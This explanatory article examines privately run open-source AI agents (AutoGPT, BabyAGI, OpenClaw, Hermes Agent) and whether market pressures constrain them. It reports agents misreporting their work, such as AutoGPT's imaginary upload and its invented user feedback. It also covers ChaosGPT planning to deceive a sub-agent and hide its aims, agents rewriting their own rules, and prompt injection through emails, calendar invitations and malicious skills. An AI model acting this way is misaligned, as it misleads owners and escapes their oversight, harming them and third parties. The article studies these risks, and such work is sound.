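# Open-source AI agents run by private individuals, and how far market constraints reach them

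## What does it mean to run an AI agent outside procurement?

An AI agent is a language model placed in a program that lets it choose and carry out a series of actions toward a goal. It can send an email, run a command or book a flight, whereas a chatbot returns text for a person to use. Private individuals have been able to run agents on their own computers since 2023, when the free programs AutoGPT and BabyAGI appeared. The best known in early 2026 was OpenClaw, a free program by the developer Peter Steinberger that users instruct through ordinary chat apps.

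Companies usually get AI agents through procurement, the process of vetting, contracting for and approving a product before using it, but private individuals have no such process. A common argument about where AI is heading holds that paying customers, backed by auditors and insurers, will prefer AI that does limited, checkable work to AI that acts freely. People who install agents for themselves show the limits of this argument, because no paying customer, auditor or insurer stands between them and the software.

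### The parts of an agent and who controls them

Definitions of "agent" vary in how much independence they require. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insuring AI, limits the word to systems that take consequential actions with little or no human oversight. The broader definition above also covers an agent that stops for approval before each step, which is useful because the owner decides how often the agent stops. The owner is the private person who installs the agent, sets its instructions and gives it access to accounts and machines.

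The program around the model is the agent framework, or harness. It sends the model the goal and a record of earlier steps, receives a proposed action as text, carries it out with tools such as a browser, a mail account or a command line, and sends back the result. It also stores memory between sessions and can load skills, which are add-on instructions, often with code, for new tasks. The framework and the model are separate products, often from different makers. In Scientific American's *OpenClaw*, an account from early 2026, Deni Ellis Béchard installs the free framework and then chooses Anthropic's model, Claude, to use with it, though ChatGPT was also an option.

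An AI agent has three layers that can be open or closed largely independently. The first is the framework's code. If it is open, anyone may read, copy and change it, and its author cannot recall copies already in circulation. The second is the model's weights, its trained parameters, which anyone can download and run on suitable hardware if the model is open-weight. The third is the service that runs the model. A model provider sells access to a model on servers it owns or rents, and a model that customers reach over the internet in this way is called an API model. The provider counts use in tokens (a token is roughly a short word or part of one) and can monitor or refuse that use. The agent's owner must go through such a service if the model's weights are closed, but can also run the model on their own machine if the weights are open.

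"Open-source agent" usually describes only the first layer. Béchard's assistant had open code and ran on his own computer, but all its decisions came from a closed model on someone else's servers.

### One email agent, acquired twice

Suppose an accounting firm with two hundred staff wants an agent to read incoming mail, answer routine questions and pass on the rest. The firm would go through the usual stages of buying business software, and the literature on insuring AI gives some idea of how well those stages work.

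The firm's security team first sends the vendor a questionnaire about where it keeps the mail, who can read it, and what happens when a stranger's email contains hidden instructions addressed to the agent, an attack known as prompt injection. If the answers satisfy the team, lawyers negotiate a contract that sets out what the product must do and who pays when it fails. The contract may favour the vendor. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), a paper on pricing the losses agents cause, notes that providers often disclaim responsibility for consequential damage.

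Next the firm decides what the agent may do. *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI* (2026) describes a strict method in which the company turns its operations into a list of explicit, versioned and auditable actions, and the model may take only those actions. For the accountants, the list might include replying to existing clients about appointments but exclude forwarding attachments. An agent limited in this way is a bounded system, meaning an AI system confined to defined tasks, permissions and checkpoints so that people can test and audit its behaviour.

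The product also logs every message it reads and sends, and an auditor may examine the log. AI auditors vary in quality. Trout and colleagues cite an estimate that more than 500 firms sell AI assurance in the United Kingdom, and add that few if any are certified by the national accreditation body.

Insurance comes next, though insurers often cover agents unintentionally. According to Trout and colleagues, over 90% of insurers' exposure to agent risk in March 2026 came from "silent coverage", meaning older cyber or liability policies that neither mention agents nor price them. Some insurers have begun to exclude AI losses instead. A post published by the Institute for Law & AI lists start-ups such as Armilla AI, Testudo and Vouch that compete to price AI risk or cover it directly. Finally, the firm names a manager who answers for the agent. In a Deloitte survey that Trout and colleagues cite,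 however, only one business in five reported a mature model for governing autonomous agents. A fair comparison with privately run agents therefore has to account for the gaps in companies' own checks, some of which are serious.

Now one person does it in an evening. Béchard's set-up consisted of choosing a name ("Cy"), a personality and a "vibe" (he took "sharp and efficient" over "chaotic"), selecting the model and connecting WhatsApp and Telegram. When he later wanted voice memos transcribed, the agent downloaded transcription software from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, installed it and did the job. In the accounting firm that download would have been a procurement decision of its own. Other owners, he reports, have OpenClaw send their email and summarise their inboxes. For them the checks drop out roughly in this order:

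| What the owner does | What disappears |
|---|---|
| Downloads the framework | The security questionnaire; no vendor is selling anything, so nobody has to answer one |
| Accepts the software licence and the model provider's terms | The negotiated contract; the owner takes the terms as they stand |
| Connects the mailbox | Approval of the permissions by a second person |
| Leaves the agent running | The outside reader of the log, even where the framework keeps one |
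| Adds a skill, or lets the agent install new software | The fresh review that a changed product would get |
| Discovers a mistake | Usually, any insurance policy written with an agent in mind, and any manager to report to |

A private owner may still be careful. Béchard advises treating OpenClaw like a new hire, with minimum permissions and close supervision, and a friend of his planned to give his own agent a preloaded credit card with a $100 limit. That card is a good bound, and private owners can build bounded systems if they choose, but no one is in a position to require them to.

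The owner's care also doesn't automatically extend to everyone the agent deals with. If the agent forwards a friend's medical news to the wrong address, the friend bears most of the loss. This is third-party harm, a loss that falls on someone other than the owner and that the owner doesn't pay for unless forced to. The accounting firm can cause it too, but it has a contract with its clients, a reputation among them and probably a liability policy.

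### Borderline cases

An AI agent is outside procurement if no one other than the person running it could have refused it before it got access to anything. This is a better test than whether that person is a hobbyist.

A freelance bookkeeper who installs the same email agent is a business, and she handles other people's money. But she has to handle security, legal questions and management responsibility herself, so in most respects her position is like a private owner's. Market constraints may still reach her through a client contract that forbids putting the client's data through outside software, or through professional liability insurance. If her policy doesn't mention AI, her insurer could be covering the agent without knowing about it.

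A private agent that an employee connects to a work mailbox is harder to classify, because it runs inside an organisation but never went through the organisation's procurement process. The employer's contracts and insurance still exist, and the employer may well bear any loss the agent causes, but no one there agreed to the risk.

Some companies take an open framework, run it on their own servers and rent it out by the month. The code is identical to what the owner could download for free, but the hosted copy comes with a seller who has terms of service, a payment record and the power to switch it off. A private subscriber still hasn't vetted the agent or had anyone else vet it, so a supplier's control has returned without the buyer's checks. If the accounting firm rents the same hosted copy after its usual review, the agent is inside procurement even though its code is open.

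### The claim about market constraints

A market constraint is a limit on how AI is used that comes from buyers, auditors, insurers, prices or expected liability. The argument that such limits will steer AI toward bounded systems can be laid out in five steps:

1. Buyers want reliability. An organisation that pays for AI wants to know beforehand how it will behave.
2. Auditors want records. They can vouch only for a system with defined tasks and a trail of what it did.
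3. Insurers want predictable losses. They decline, exclude or charge heavily for what they cannot estimate.
4. Bounded systems meet these three wants better than systems that act freely.
5. So demand favours bounded systems, even where no law requires them.

The conclusion also depends on the rarely stated premise that AI use, or at least the use that can do serious damage, passes through buyers, auditors and insurers. Private owners are a reason to doubt this premise.

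Different writers defend different parts of the argument. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) give its broadest context in *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI's economic effects to take decades because adoption is slow, and they expect people and organisations to remain mainly in control, with more and more human work consisting of controlling AI. According to a summary by the Austin ML Journal Club, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they think market incentives can align with safety where people can trace a harm to its source and liability is settled, as in aviation and self-driving cars, but not where these conditions are missing, as in social media. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they write that their argument about slow adoption concerns the labour market, and that an attacker can do harm without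 going through an organisation's adoption process. A hobbyist running an email agent, though not an attacker, also bypasses that process.

Some survey evidence supports the first premise. In one survey that Trout and colleagues cite, about 60% of business leaders said they had deliberately slowed their use of AI over worries about errors and malfunctions. In *OpenClaw is the bad boy of AI agents* (Goldman, 2026), Ben Seri of the security company Zafran says that companies will adopt OpenClaw much more slowly than individuals, and that for individuals the absence of rules is "part of the game". If he is right, the two groups differ in their attitudes to rules as well as in the procedures they have to follow.

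The case for the second premise comes from *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which argues that developers who pass rigorous outside audits win the trust of hesitant companies and agencies and stand out when those customers compare products. The audits it describes examine the safety and security practices of the leading AI developers, not how an individual's agent handles their email.

Insurers have attracted the most writing, and the most ambitious. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* argues that insurers can't cover a general-purpose agent by itself, but can price a monitored piece of work done for a particular customer in a defined role, with a trace of each step. If so, insurability more or less requires a bounded system. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) goes further and calls insurance the boundary of the product. Its example is ElevenLabs, a voice-AI company that put its agents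 through simulated attacks to earn a certificate from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, so that insurers would cover them. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) uses the strongest wording. It proposes machine-readable certificates, without which a system would be "uninsurable, and therefore commercially unusable".

Trout (2025) makes a more guarded, scholarly case in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, which asks when insurance reduces harm compared with liability alone. Insurance creates moral hazard, since people take less care when someone else pays. Insurers can counter this with deductibles, risk-based premiums, monitoring, and conditions on coverage, and they have a "net regulatory effect" only when these measures outweigh the moral hazard. Trout finds much less room for this effect with small risks and product accidents, where market forces already add to the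 pressure of liability, and concludes that achieving the full effect among the leading AI developers would require a legal mandate, not just demand. Trout also works for the underwriting company that certified ElevenLabs and is lead author of *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, although the 2025 article states that the company did not fund it.

Both sides draw on the history of cyber insurance but read it differently. *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*, published by Tech Policy Press, argues that nervous insurers helped make multi-factor authentication standard in the 2010s. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), the law professor Daniel Schwarcz and the cybersecurity scholar Josephine Wolff say they think the insurers mostly failed. They describe long questionnaires that missed how companies had configured their safeguards, and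 premiums based on a customer's revenue or industry because insurers could not measure its security. A company that spent more on protection often paid no less for cover. Schwarcz and Wolff expect worse with agents, whose failures are varied and often invisible from outside. If they are right, premise 3 may correctly describe what insurers want but have little bearing on premise 5, because insurers cannot reward bounded systems if they cannot tell them from loose ones.

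Insurance may also increase the use of AI. *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (2026) describes a 300-day simulation in which language models acted as firms, and access to insurance raised adoption and reduced bankruptcies. The claim is about which kind of AI firms adopt, not how much, so this result is consistent with the claim only if insurers direct the extra adoption toward bounded systems.

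### The contrary argument

The best-known case on the other side is *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern that predates today's language-model agents. It builds on a distinction Holden Karnofsky drew when he was asking whether advanced AI could be kept safe as a tool. A tool works out the best action and shows it to a person, whereas an agent takes the action itself. Gwern replies that tools will lose to agents, partly because agents are worth more to the people who use them.

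Part of the reply rests on Amdahl's law. If a human takes up a share *h* of the total time, even an infinitely fast machine can make the whole process at most 1/*h* times faster. Gwern's example is a trading system in which human oversight accounts for half the delay, so it can never run more than twice as fast as it does now. If the email agent's user needs three minutes to write a reply and one to read it over and press send, instant drafting makes the process four times faster. The only way to go faster is to stop reading the replies. As the model improves, the minute of checking increasingly looks like the main source of delay.

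Gwern adds that people get worse at checking a machine's work when they do it less. From around 2007, human players in "advanced chess", where people play with computer help, began losing games by overruling their machines or misclicking. He also argues that users want results, just as people who ask for driving directions want to arrive. Regulation, fear of rare disasters and worry about many systems failing together may slow the move to agents, he writes, "but the pressure will always be there." The more recent *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, likewise attributes AI companies' push toward agents to business sense and user demand.

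Gwern argues against systems that take no actions, whereas a bounded system acts within limits, so a market full of tightly limited agents would partly support both arguments. They disagree about whether the limits last. On the market-constraint view, buyers keep spending a minute to check each reply because someone will hold them to account for it, while on Gwern's view they stop checking as soon as they can tolerate the mistakes. The private owner of an email agent could save the same minute and answers to fewer people, so if Gwern is right, private owners should be the first to remove the limits.

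## What did AutoGPT and BabyAGI do in 2023, and why did they disappoint?

Private owners first got the chance to remove the limits in the spring of 2023, when two free programs for running a language model without step-by-step supervision came out. Yohei Nakajima, a venture capitalist, shared the design behind BabyAGI on 28 March, and Toran Bruce Richards, a game designer, released AutoGPT on 30 March. Nakajima had GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, write the code, according to *On AutoGPT* (2023), an essay by Zvi Mowshowitz, a widely read writer on AI risk. Both programs ran on OpenAI's closed models, so owners needed an OpenAI account and paid for each request.

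*Auto-GPT Unmasked* (Xiao, 2023) reported that AutoGPT had 44,000 GitHub stars after seven days. A star is a bookmark that takes one click to add, so the figure measures curiosity better than use. AutoGPT went to the top of GitHub's rankings, and by 15 April Fortune had published Kahn's *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?* (2023). Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, called AutoGPTs the "next frontier of prompt engineering", according to Latent Space's *The Anatomy of Autonomy*.

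### How the two loops worked

BabyAGI starts from an objective and one initial task, and then repeats four steps:

1. It takes the first task on its list and sends it to the model, together with the objective and some earlier results.
2. It stores the model's response.
3. It asks the model which new tasks follow from that response, and adds them to the list.
4. It asks the model to put the list in order of priority, and goes back to step 1.

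The store is a vector database, as Belcic and Stryker explain in *What is BabyAGI?* The program turns each result into an embedding, a long list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and later retrieves the results closest to what it is working on. Searching by similarity is a poor substitute for a record of which tasks are finished. In the simplest version, the model also "executed" tasks in step 1 only by writing a response, so if the task was "phone three caterers", it would write about phoning caterers without calling any.

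AutoGPT could do more. The owner gave the agent a name, a role and up to five goals. On each turn, the model returned thoughts, reasoning, a plan, a criticism of its own work and a command, such as searching the web or writing a file. The program ran the command and added the result to the record for the next turn. When Corin (2023), in *Auto-GPT*, gave it a goal about a financial portfolio, its thoughts on the first turn were that it needed to know the state of the market and would start with a Google search. Its reasoning was that informed decisions need up-to-date information.

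Tom's Hardware's *Auto-GPT and BabyAGI Are AI's New Hotness, But They Suck Right Now* describes a longer run, in which Avram Piltch asked AutoGPT for a three-page website for a fictional web design firm. On the first turn, the model proposed starting with the home page and looking at competitors' sites for ideas, and it planned to start a second agent to write the files. It then noted that the privacy policy had to be "absolutely accurate". At some point it turned to uploading the pages to a web server, although Piltch had given it no login and knew of no command for uploading. Nothing was uploaded, but the next turn's thoughts included a resolution to focus on "our successes" with the transfer, which added a false success to the record that later turns would build on.

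After 45 minutes and dozens of steps, Piltch had his three pages. The privacy policy listed names, addresses and browsing behaviour among the data the firm might collect, although he had told the agent that the firm collected no data.

By default, AutoGPT required its owner's approval before each command. The owner could type "y -100" to approve the next hundred steps at once, or turn on "continuous mode" to skip approval entirely. BabyAGI had no approval step. From the first weeks, then, owners could run either program without Gwern's minute of checking, and they didn't have to persuade anyone to remove it.

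### What testers found

Piltch asked BabyAGI for five how-to articles about Windows 11. It listed five and wrote the first, then repeatedly rewrote the whole list and started again at number one, sometimes with a topic it had covered two steps earlier. It was still generating new topics when he stopped it. Given a similar assignment, AutoGPT output a plan to test its draft on a sample group of users. Piltch gave permission because he was curious how it would find any. About ten seconds later, it reported that it had refined the tutorial based on their feedback. The text had barely changed, and the instructions still put the Start menu in the wrong corner of the screen.

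Chatterjee reported in *You Shouldn’t Get on the AutoGPT Hype Train Yet* that many developers found AutoGPT got stuck in loops and produced no results over long runs. A user commenting on Mowshowitz's essay said the agent constantly went off on tangents and kept choosing the command "do_nothing". Mowshowitz noted that some people found AutoGPT good for market research, and faster than asking GPT-4 the questions themselves. But he said it had so far accomplished "absolutely nothing", then softened that slightly.

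Piltch probably overstated one complaint, that an owner had no chance to step in before the end. A reader pointed out that AutoGPT's approval prompt also accepted comments, though the program didn't ask for them. A human designer with so little information about the firm would have asked questions, but AutoGPT filled the gaps with invented facts.

Much of the looping came from the agents' limited memory. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and Karpathy blamed this limit for AutoGPT's tendency to "go off the rails". Once earlier steps dropped out of the window, the agent could recall them only through a database search. If the search missed a finished task, the model could propose it again.

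Each repetition cost money. GPT-4's price at the time started at about 3 cents per 1,000 tokens sent and 6 cents per 1,000 received, and an agent resends much of its record on every turn. A turn with 6,000 tokens sent and 500 received would have cost 21 cents, and fifty such turns $10.50, whether or not they accomplished anything. Piltch's requests were cheaper, a fraction of a cent each by his estimate, and he thought the few dollars of credit that came with a new account might be enough for experimenting. But if an owner left BabyAGI unattended, it could keep running until the account was empty.

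### Why small mistakes were enough

Suppose each step in a task succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, and a single failure causes the whole task to fail. The chance of completing *n* steps is then *p*ⁿ. An agent that gets 95% of its steps right would complete a 20-step task only about 36% of the time.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 12% | 0.5% |
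| 95% | 60% | 36% | 8% |
| 99% | 90% | 82% | 61% |

The same arithmetic makes improvement look sudden. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time has a less than 50% chance of finishing a task once it reaches 14 steps, while at 99% that takes 69 steps. Someone who tries both agents on a 30-step errand will find the first nearly useless and the second fairly good, even though the difference on any single step is hard to notice.

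This simple model leaves out a good deal, most importantly recovery from errors. If the agent notices four in five of its failed steps and gets one more try at each, the success rate per step rises from 95% to 98.8%, and the chance of finishing 20 steps rises from 36% to about 79%. AutoGPT's "criticism" attempted this kind of check, but it used the same language model that had made the mistake and the same faulty record. An owner is a better check as long as they keep reading each step.

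The assumption that steps are independent is also wrong, and it probably makes AutoGPT's chance of success look higher than it was. Once the imaginary upload was in the record, later steps started from a falsehood. The odds also vary from step to step. AutoGPT had no tools for testing a tutorial on real users, so that step would have failed however well the others went. But many mistakes don't matter much, and a task can still succeed despite a clumsy search or an ugly heading. The 36% figure is best taken as an illustration of why long tasks are hard, because it assumes a 95% success rate per step and nobody had measured AutoGPT's actual rate.

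### ChaosGPT

On 5 April 2023, six days after AutoGPT's release, an anonymous user posted a video of a modified copy called ChaosGPT. Its owner told it to wipe out humanity, take over the world, spread chaos, manipulate people and become immortal. The owner ran it in continuous mode despite a warning, quoted by The Quint, that the agent might "run forever or carry out actions you would not usually authorize".

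According to Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to ‘Destroy Humanity’* (2023), ChaosGPT searched Google for the most destructive weapons, found a news article about the Tsar Bomba, a Soviet nuclear device tested in 1961, and planned a tweet to attract people interested in such weapons. It started a second agent, running on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, to research weapons, but that agent replied that it was focused only on peace. ChaosGPT then planned to deceive it into ignoring its instructions, and when this failed, went back to searching Google. By the time Vice wrote, the experiment had produced two tweets, on an account with 19 followers.

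A second video followed within days. The agent had ranked its goals by how achievable they were and chosen to pursue manipulation through Twitter. Vice's *AI Tasked With ‘Destroying Humanity’ Now ‘Working on Control Over Humanity’* reported that the account had about 2,600 followers by then. The agent wrote that it would hide its purposes, but it tweeted that "The masses are easily swayed", with the hashtag #Domination. The first video drew a larger audience than the account, with over 119,000 views in a week according to Know Your Meme.

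Nothing came of ChaosGPT mainly because it had neither the means nor the ability to carry out its goal. The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI* lists what it could do: browse, save files, run code and talk to other agents. Those abilities aren't enough to get a nuclear weapon. Running code could in principle do damage, but the model showed no sign of knowing how to do damage that way. OpenAI's training of the model also had some effect. The second agent refused, and The Decoder reports that ChaosGPT planned to manipulate people only within the law. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, approvingly noted another case, in which BabyAGI declined to turn the world into paperclips, a stock example of a disastrous goal.

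That training wasn't much of a safeguard, however. The Decoder says ChaosGPT ran on GPT-3.5, so the same model, or a close relative, accepted the goal of destroying humanity in one role and refused to look up weapons in another. All these accounts depend on videos posted by the owner, who plainly wanted an audience, so ChaosGPT is better evidence of what an owner was willing to try than of what an agent would do unobserved.

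### How people read it at the time

Mowshowitz thought the episode refuted the hope that AI could stay a tool, which depended on nobody wrapping code around a model to make it an agent. "We've checked with actual humans about the possibility of kindly not doing that," he wrote. "Didn't go great." His answer to why an AI would ever want to destroy humanity was now that people would tell it to.

He was nevertheless glad that it had happened early. He worried about an "agent overhang", in which models become very capable while still answering questions one at a time, and then someone turns them into agents overnight. Building agents from weak models would give people warnings and time to correct mistakes. A commenter on *Auto-GPT open sourced disaster*, a forum thread from the same weeks, similarly hoped for an accident bad enough to alarm governments but small enough to contain.

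The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, was more pessimistic. It wrote in its *AI Safety Newsletter #2* that AutoGPT was a step toward dangerous deployment because it limited human oversight. It said ChaosGPT lacked "both the intelligence and the means" to do harm, but once somebody builds an AI that has both, a single person could order it to cause harm.

Some of Mowshowitz's readers thought he had drawn his conclusion too quickly. One objected that nobody had really asked people to refrain, since those worried about AI had offered "lackluster pushback" and weren't calling for bans. This seems right as far as it goes. The events of spring 2023 show what people do when the software is free and no one tries to stop them, but they don't show whether a serious attempt to stop them would work.

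Another reader expected social pressure, instead of commercial pressure, to restrain owners. Those who skipped obvious precautions, such as a spending limit, would have accidents. The press would cover the accidents that hurt other people heavily, and careful owners would then look down on careless ones. A reply pointed out that anyone with a leaked model could retrain it to remove its ethical limits. One person had written a kill switch for AutoGPT and submitted it to the project, so at least a few of these hobbyists were thinking about limits though no auditor required it. Others were less serious, and according to another comment, the most common trial task on AutoGPT's chat server was "make paperclips".

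A less alarmed reading is that the agents weren't useful, and the excitement wore off without anyone passing a rule. In 2023, the venture firm Sequoia Capital's *Agents on the Brain* called the traction of autonomous agents "undeniable" but their usefulness for real tasks unclear. Piltch couldn't find a single practical job that either program did well. This lack of usefulness was a market constraint of sorts. It reached private owners, whom no procurement office could reach, because they pay for tokens and want something in return. It even pushed toward bounded systems. Piltch concluded that the agents might be "too autonomous to be useful", and he wanted a program that stopped to ask questions.

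I find this reading convincing as an account of 2023 and weak as a reassurance, because what put Piltch off was bad output.

If the pages had been good, he would have had little reason to want the questions. Low usefulness also limits both harmless and harmful agents, but only until the models improve.

Mowshowitz expected that to happen fairly soon, because he saw a large payoff for whoever made agents work. Sarah Constantin, with whom he was arguing, thought the financial incentives were weaker and doubted that agents of this type would become dangerous in the 2020s. Investors were at least willing to bet that agents would be useful, and AutoGPT's parent company raised $12 million in October 2023.

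### What changed by 2025

Mowshowitz thought developers could fix many of the faults by adjusting the program around the model. He considered an agent caught in a loop "easy enough to fix" and was sure that better memory and prompts would help. They did, but changes in how AI companies trained the models probably mattered more.

The models of early 2023 had learned mostly by predicting the next word in existing text, and then from people's ratings of their chat answers. This prepared them well for answering questions but gave them little practice at taking twenty actions in a row. They had even less practice at recovering from their own mistakes along the way, because the text they learned from rarely included those mistakes.

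From 2024 the companies relied much more on reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, for tasks whose results a computer can check. The model attempts a programming problem many times, a separate program tests whether the code works, and training makes the choices behind the successful attempts more likely. Some successful attempts include a mistake and its correction, so the model also learns to correct itself. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, made this approach widely known. Companies also trained models to call tools in a set format, which AutoGPT had tried to achieve through instructions alone. Context windows grew as well.

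In January 2025 OpenAI released Operator, an agent that filled in forms and placed orders through a web browser. Its model could read the screen and had been trained to reason through reinforcement learning. Such training can raise both the success rate per step and the share of failures the agent catches, the two numbers in the earlier arithmetic. If each step succeeded 99% of the time, and the agent caught and retried four in five failures as before, it would finish a 20-step task about 96% of the time.

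*The Real Limits of AI Agents in 2025*, a blog post by the software company Serokell, argued that small mistakes at each step still made fully autonomous agents fail in practice. Serokell had built many agents, so its experience deserves some weight, but multiplying error rates across steps can't by itself show whether agents will fail. That depends on how often a given model errs and how often it recovers, and both had changed since 2023. The loop had changed much less, and people who installed OpenClaw in early 2026 were running much the same kind of program with a model trained to work in such a loop.

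## How do the open agents of 2026 work, and how reliable are they?

OpenClaw kept AutoGPT's basic loop, and Peter Steinberger mainly added a way to reach it from a phone. According to TechTarget's *OpenClaw and Moltbook explained*, he built the prototype in an hour. It was a script that connected WhatsApp to Claude so that he could text the model.

Steinberger, who had earlier founded a PDF software company, released the program as Clawdbot on 24 November 2025. *ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026), a scheme for classifying agent platforms, describes the first version as a weekend project that ran only on Macs, took instructions through WhatsApp and had no system for add-ons. Anthropic thought the name was too close to Claude, so Steinberger renamed the program Moltbot on 27 January 2026. He disliked the new name, Scientific American reports, and changed it to OpenClaw two days later. By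 then the program had add-ons called skills, an online marketplace for them and support for other companies' models. OpenAI hired Steinberger in February, and the project moved to a foundation.

### From a text message to a finished task

The centre of OpenClaw is the gateway, a program that runs all the time in the background on the owner's machine and connects chat apps to the model. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, trace what happens when an owner texts a request to put next week's weather forecast in a spreadsheet:

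1. The gateway receives the message and checks that the sender may talk to the agent, for example against a list of approved accounts.
2. The framework gathers the recent conversation, relevant memories (such as where the owner lives), the agent's standing instructions and a description of each tool and skill. It combines all this into one long text and adds the owner's message.
3. The model replies with a request to call a weather service. The framework makes the call and adds the forecast to the record.
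4. The model reads the longer record and replies with a request to write the spreadsheet. The framework writes the file and records the result.
5. When the model signals that it has finished, or reaches the maximum number of steps, the gateway sends a closing message to the chat.

The owner sees the agent's final message and, depending on the settings, some of what came before it. If the agent looked up the wrong town, the owner may not notice without opening the spreadsheet.

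The program has the permissions of the user account it runs under, according to TechTarget. It can therefore read or delete any file that the owner could from that account. Under the accounting firm's strict method, the model could take only the actions on a list. But an OpenClaw owner starts with nearly everything allowed and has to take permissions away, for instance by turning on the framework's optional sandbox, a closed-off area that limits what the program can reach.

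Taking them away requires some skill. Li and colleagues credit OpenClaw with making agents accessible to non-technical people for the first time, but Steinberger told CNBC that it was "not meant for non-technical users". The blog post *Who is OpenClaw for?* lists what an owner has to manage, including a background process, the keys that give access to a model and the pairing of each chat app. Both descriptions can be true, because texting the agent is easy once it works, but a beginner who gets that far may still not know how to restrict it.

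### The files that make up the agent

Much of the difference between one person's OpenClaw and another's comes from a folder of text files. OpenClaw's documentation lists AGENTS.md, which holds operating instructions and some memory, and SOUL.md, which sets the agent's persona, tone and boundaries. The agent starts by asking a new owner questions, a step that users call "hatching", and the answers supply the name and style that go into such files. The framework loads these files into the model's context, so an owner can change how the agent behaves by editing a paragraph.

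Pirch and colleagues point out that the boundaries set in files like SOUL.md only guide what the model writes, and that later text in the context can override them. If an owner writes "never spend more than $100" in SOUL.md, the model will probably comply most of the time, but nothing in the software stops a larger payment. The preloaded card that Béchard's friend planned to use would stop it, regardless of what the model had read.

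In the agents that Pirch and colleagues examined, memory also consists of text files, with lasting lessons kept apart from daily notes. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026) describes a more elaborate arrangement with several kinds of database. The paper covers what such agents typically use, so the difference may come from how owners set them up. Text files have the advantage that an owner can open them and read what the agent has stored.

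An agent can't load everything it has stored, because the model's context window is finite. When the text gets too long, the framework compacts it by replacing it with a shorter summary, which can leave out something important. Summer Yue, an OpenClaw user whom Willison (2026) quotes on his blog, had told her agent to suggest emails for deletion and do nothing until she approved. Her inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and the summary left out that instruction.

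Skills give an agent new abilities. Wang and colleagues divide a skill into a description that helps the model decide when to use it, written instructions, and supporting material such as scripts and templates. Pirch and colleagues stress that the model chooses its actions as it follows a skill, so the same skill can lead to different actions with a different model or conversation. They count over a million skills in online marketplaces, some of them malicious.

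### A task that no message starts

OpenClaw can also act without a new message from its owner. It regularly checks for scheduled jobs, and a "heartbeat" wakes the agent at intervals to see whether anything needs doing. noeticstech's *OpenClaw Reference Guide*, an unofficial manual, gives the example of a job that runs at seven every morning, in which the agent reads the day's calendar, checks the workplace chat app Slack for urgent messages and sends a briefing to the owner's Telegram.

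At seven, the framework assembles the same kind of text as before, with the scheduled job in place of the owner's message. The model requests the calendar, then the Slack messages, and writes the briefing, which the gateway delivers. The owner may have written the instruction weeks earlier and be asleep when it runs. Most of the new text that morning comes from calendar invitations and Slack messages sent by other people. If an invitation or message contains hidden instructions, the model reads those too.

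Whether an OpenClaw agent runs a scheduled task on time can depend on its model's judgement. clawdbytes (2026), an aggregator site, summarises an experiment in which Claude installed OpenClaw on a rented server and wrote a job for 08:30 into a file called HEARTBEAT.md. The framework showed the file to the agent's model, which had to compare "08:30" with the current time, whereas Claude had expected the software to treat the file as a timetable. The model, the small Mistral Small 3.2, repeatedly replied that nothing needed doing. This is a secondhand account of one installation, so it can't show how often jobs are missed. OpenClaw also supports conventional timers, which owners can use for jobs that must run on time.

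### What is new since 2023

An AutoGPT run started with a stated goal and produced a stream of text on the owner's screen. If it went wrong, someone could usually find out why by reading the text from the start. OpenClaw adds four abilities that make it more useful and autonomous, but each also makes its failures harder to trace this way.

Because an OpenClaw agent runs continuously, its owner no longer has to choose when it acts. AutoGPT could also skip approvals, but only on a job that someone had just started. If an OpenClaw agent sends a strange email at four in the morning, an investigator may find no request that prompted it, and would need to know what was on the agent's schedule at the time and what it had read since it was last activated.

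Memory between sessions saves the owner from repeating instructions and lets the agent act on preferences that nobody has mentioned for weeks. It also means that an old conversation may cause a later action. Pirch and colleagues warn that compaction, which summarises earlier conversation, can preserve a tool's error, or text that an attacker planted, and carry it into later behaviour. By then, only the summary may be left.

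When an agent installs a skill or other software, it gains an ability that its owner may never have examined. Béchard's agent installed software this way when he asked for transcriptions. Knowing which skill an agent used doesn't establish what the agent did, because the model has freedom in how it follows the skill. An investigator would also need the skill's exact version, the model and the surrounding text.

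Agents that can change their own instructions have the most freedom. Pirch and colleagues note that OpenClaw-style agents can modify their own code. The Decoder's *An OpenClaw AI agent asked to delete a confidential email* describes a study called "Agents of Chaos", in which six OpenClaw agents ran around the clock and could rewrite their own configuration files. If such an agent loosens a rule and then causes damage, the owner's original rule doesn't explain the damage. If the agent later restores the rule, the file will look as though the rule had applied all along.

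Keeping dated copies of the files would solve much of this problem, because they are plain text and easy to compare. OpenClaw's documentation has a guide to backing them up, but owners don't have to follow it. Pirch and colleagues compare OpenClaw with operating systems and list system logging as missing. The program keeps a history of each session, but they class this as temporary data that the system can delete once a task ends, and the accounting firm's auditor would ask for a record that is harder to delete.

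### Hermes Agent and the sandboxed designs

Hermes Agent, from the AI company Nous Research, resembles OpenClaw in most respects. It is free, connects to chat apps, runs scheduled jobs unattended and keeps a memory across these apps and jobs. Its distinctive feature is that it writes its own skills. After working out how to do a task, it can save the method for next time. Nous Research says on its product page, *Hermes Agent*, that the agent "never forgets how it solved a problem".

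That is a seller's claim, and the page gives no measurements to support it. Saving methods is still sensible, because the agent doesn't have to work everything out again. But if the agent wrongly counts a failed task as solved, as AutoGPT did with its imaginary upload, it can save a faulty method that the owner didn't write and may never read.

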